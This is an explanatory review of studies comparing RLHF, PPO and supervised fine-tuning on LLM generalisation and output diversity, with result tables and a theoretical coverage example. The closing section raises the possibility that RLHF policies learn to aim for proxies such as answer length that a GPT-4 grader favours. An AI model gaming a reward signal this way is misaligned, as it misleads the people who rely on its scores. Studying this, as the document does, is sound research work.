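*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three policies built on Meta's LLaMA 7B to separate the stages. The first had only SFT. The second had SFT followed by RLHF, using PPO. The third was best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, which helps show whether any benefit comes from the reward model alone or from training on its scores.

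In one task, the policies were trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the other, models from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm followed general instructions. One new test set, AlpacaEval, combined instructions from several public datasets. Another, Sequential Instructions, contained prompts that each required several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining the choice.

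GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer. The table ranks the three methods by how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs.

| Test inputs | Ranking, best first | Drop compared with familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | – |
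| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on every test, but it was already better on familiar inputs. When the inputs changed, its performance clearly dropped less than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. In direct comparisons, its win rate against SFT was also about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. The paper's conclusion that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift is therefore based mostly on one test set, and Kirk and colleagues themselves call the results on this point mixed.

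The reward model for summaries carried over well from Reddit posts to news articles. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles, where people also agree with each other less. The model was tested on ordinary summaries, not ones that a policy had optimised to score highly, so this result is consistent with the evidence on overoptimisation.

GPT-4 agreed with human labels about as often as people agree with each other. But when two people also compared the outputs with the references for 25 news articles, they gave both RLHF and SFT a win rate of 30%, while GPT-4 gave RLHF 24% and SFT 8%. The difference could be chance with so few articles, but it means that RLHF's advantage on news depends on GPT-4's judgement.

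The researchers also trained OPT models, an older family from Meta, at five sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by length, sentiment or forum, then trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest size, best-of-64 sampling performed best and SFT worst on both familiar and new posts. Results varied little between random seeds for SFT and RLHF, but varied more for reward models.

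These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the study doesn't explain why RLHF did better. It cites a hypothesis that SFT can train a model to assert things that contradict what it learned in pretraining, whereas RLHF works with the model's own answers. It also cites imitation learning research in which policies generalised better when they trained on situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

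### Less variety in the answers

RLHF made the summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. For the largest OPT model, variety of wording was 0.79 with SFT and 0.07 with RLHF, and variety of meaning was 0.45 with SFT and 0.06 with RLHF, so the RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post were nearly identical.

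Comparing summaries of different posts also shows whether RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input, an effect known as *mode collapse*. LLaMA's summaries became slightly less varied after RLHF. The largest OPT model had the same variety scores after RLHF as after SFT, 0.87 for wording and 0.73 for meaning.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty predicts some loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.05, which corresponds to β = 20. With that weight, if two summaries are equally likely before RLHF and people prefer one of them 52.5% of the time, the optimal policy produces it 88% of the time.

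This can't be the whole explanation, because a stronger penalty would then restore variety. When the researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties reduced both variety and quality, which they don't explain. A strong enough penalty should keep the policy at the SFT model, with all its variety, so training apparently ended far from the optimum.

Reduced variety is probably less harmful here than in the Frozen T-Maze, since the policy's answers don't change which prompts it trains on. The lost variety matters more for writing stories, or for best-of-n sampling, which needs different responses to choose from.

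According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), pretrained models often give probabilities that match how often they are right, but RLHF can weaken this match. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect variety in next-token predictions and variety in whole outputs.

### Card games and street directions

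In the later study *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about reinforcement learning, using verifiable rewards instead of human feedback. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In one, GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

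In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learned to move using words such as "north" and "northeast", then had to use "left" and "slightly right". The researchers also tested visual changes, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

All runs started from a model that had already been trained with some SFT. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows scores on the changed tasks.

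| Task and change | At the start | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

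PPO raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the PPO model solved only about 15% of hands with the new card values, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from SFT lowering the scores. The large gain in new cities may also be based on only a few routes, since the three percentages match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18.

The gain on cards also depended on letting the model try again after a checker identified what was wrong with its answer. With the same computing budget, PPO improved the score on new values by 5.99 points with ten checking steps and by 0.48 points with one.

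PPO also needed a suitable starting model. Without any SFT, every run on the text version of the card game failed because the checker couldn't score the model's rambling answers. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much SFT, it kept applying the old card values even after PPO.

### Why SFT failed on new instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT and looked for its cause using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to write moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right", and tested whether they could use numbers, letters or symbols instead. Success with the new names usually rose briefly during training, then fell almost to zero, so the result depended partly on when training stopped.

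To test whether the models had lost the ability to solve the puzzles, the researchers built a fake version in which the prompt said to write 1 for up, but the checker still accepted only "up". The models did about as well in this version as in ordinary puzzles, so they could still find the right move but ignored the instruction about how to write it. That instruction had been the same in every training example, so the models could succeed in training without using it.

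To fix this, the researchers replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example and defined them in the prompt. The models then did much better with unfamiliar names, and their success rate in the fake version fell sharply because they now followed the prompt. Accuracy on the original puzzles hardly changed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on varied instructions wasn't enough for harder puzzles, such as a 10 × 10 grid with two boxes after training on a 6 × 6 grid with one. When the researchers also added step-by-step reasoning to the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. But the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with wrong answers removed. SFT may therefore have passed on what Qwen3-8B had already learned through reinforcement learning.

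In the original study, PPO handled the new rules even though it, too, had trained on only one rule. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a policy closer to its starting model, which could preserve the policy's ability to read instructions. When they held SFT closer to the starting model, it handled new instructions better, but varying the prompts helped more.

### Comparing equal amounts of data

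Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually train on different data. If reinforcement learning samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions and half are correct, it trains on 80,000 correct answers, while an SFT dataset with one answer per question has 10,000. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that giving SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning greatly improved its generalisation in Qwen models. With as many examples as reinforcement learning had rollouts, SFT generalised equally well. Examples from a careful mix of sources also worked much better than examples from a single larger model, and SFT with more examples and mixed sources generalised better than reinforcement learning.

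Other work also points to the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT examples to try to narrow the gap in models that process images. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons differed in training length and in whether the examples included long reasoning. Many measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is a separate question from whether it learned new ones that generalise.

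Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries over to new inputs less well than reinforcement learning when it uses narrow examples with fixed instructions. Better data can close or reverse this gap, so it doesn't seem to be a basic limit of SFT. Reinforcement learning may still be a convenient way to get suitable data, since the policy produces many answers of its own.

All these comparisons use verifiable rewards, so they are weak evidence about RLHF. A program that checks whether an equation equals 24 works just as well with new card values, but a reward model may score new outputs wrongly.

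### A guarantee that depends on coverage

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give conditions under which a policy trained on n prompts will do nearly as well as the best policy on all prompts. They describe each response by a list of numbers, its *features* φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ\*. The policy has weights θ of its own:

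π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(θ·φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is the optimal policy from earlier with β = 1 and the learned weights in place of the true ones. If training finds the best weights for its n prompts, then with high probability the gap to the best policy, measured by reward minus the KL penalty, is at most

c / √n

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many prompts reduces this limit to a tenth. The number of human comparisons doesn't appear, because the analysis assumes that training uses the true reward.

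The guarantee requires *feature coverage*. Let V be the covariance matrix of the features among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. It records which features differ between responses, and which differ together. Every possible response's features must be a combination of V's columns, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The reason V matters is that the gradient of the training objective is

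V · (θ\* − θ)

so training can't correct an error in a direction that V doesn't cover.

In an invented example, the two features are accuracy and a confident tone, each either 0 or 1. The true reward is 2 for accuracy and 0 for tone, so θ\* = (2, 0). Every training prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at the start. One is accurate and confident, with features (1, 1), and the other is inaccurate and hesitant, with features (0, 0).

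The two features always change together, so the gradient is the same for both weights. Starting from (0, 0), they rise together and stop at (1, 1). The policy then gives the accurate response 88% of the time, as the best policy would. But if a new prompt has an accurate, hesitant response and an inaccurate, confident one, both score 1, and the policy chooses each half the time. The best policy would still choose the accurate one 88% of the time.

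More prompts of the same kind don't help. The features (1, 0) split into (½, ½), which V covers, and (½, −½), which it doesn't. The second part's length is about 0.71 however large n is, so the coverage condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply. The agents in CoinRun had a similar problem.

If 1% of the training prompts offered the second kind of choice, V would cover both directions and only the true weights would be optimal. But at the start of training, the gradient would correct an error in the shared direction 99 times as fast as an equal error in the other direction. The constant in the guarantee also gets worse as this ratio grows. Covering both directions may therefore not be enough in practice, as with the rare distinguishing levels in the cheese mazes.

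For ordinary training with noisy gradients, the guarantee adds a term that shrinks only as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of steps. Matching the 1/√n rate takes n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts. This is a worst-case limit, and real training may do much better. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features. They warn that the results may not hold for more complicated human preferences, and that a policy that generalises well will also carry over biases from its training data.

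### Which changes a policy can cope with

The size of a change to the input is a poor guide to whether a policy will still work. Renaming four moves in Sokoban changes only a few words of the prompt, but those names had never varied in training, and SFT failed almost completely. News articles differ from Reddit posts in nearly every word, yet policies trained on the posts could still summarise them, though less well. The content had varied from post to post during training.

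Broad training data helps a model handle new inputs if the data varies in the respect that later changes. In GeneralPoints, a Llama model trained on 10,000 examples that all gave the face cards the same values didn't learn to read the rule that sets those values. Similarly, Claude 4's chat training didn't prepare it for work as an agent.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether policies could still write good answers, and RLHF did well. They didn't test whether the policies had learned to aim for quality or for something that usually accompanies it. For example, RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and if GPT-4 favours length, this could have raised their scores on every test set. In the fake Sokoban puzzles, finding the right move and following the instruction led to different answers, so the puzzles could separate skill from intended behaviour. An equivalent test for RLHF would use questions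 where the longer or more agreeable answer is the worse one.
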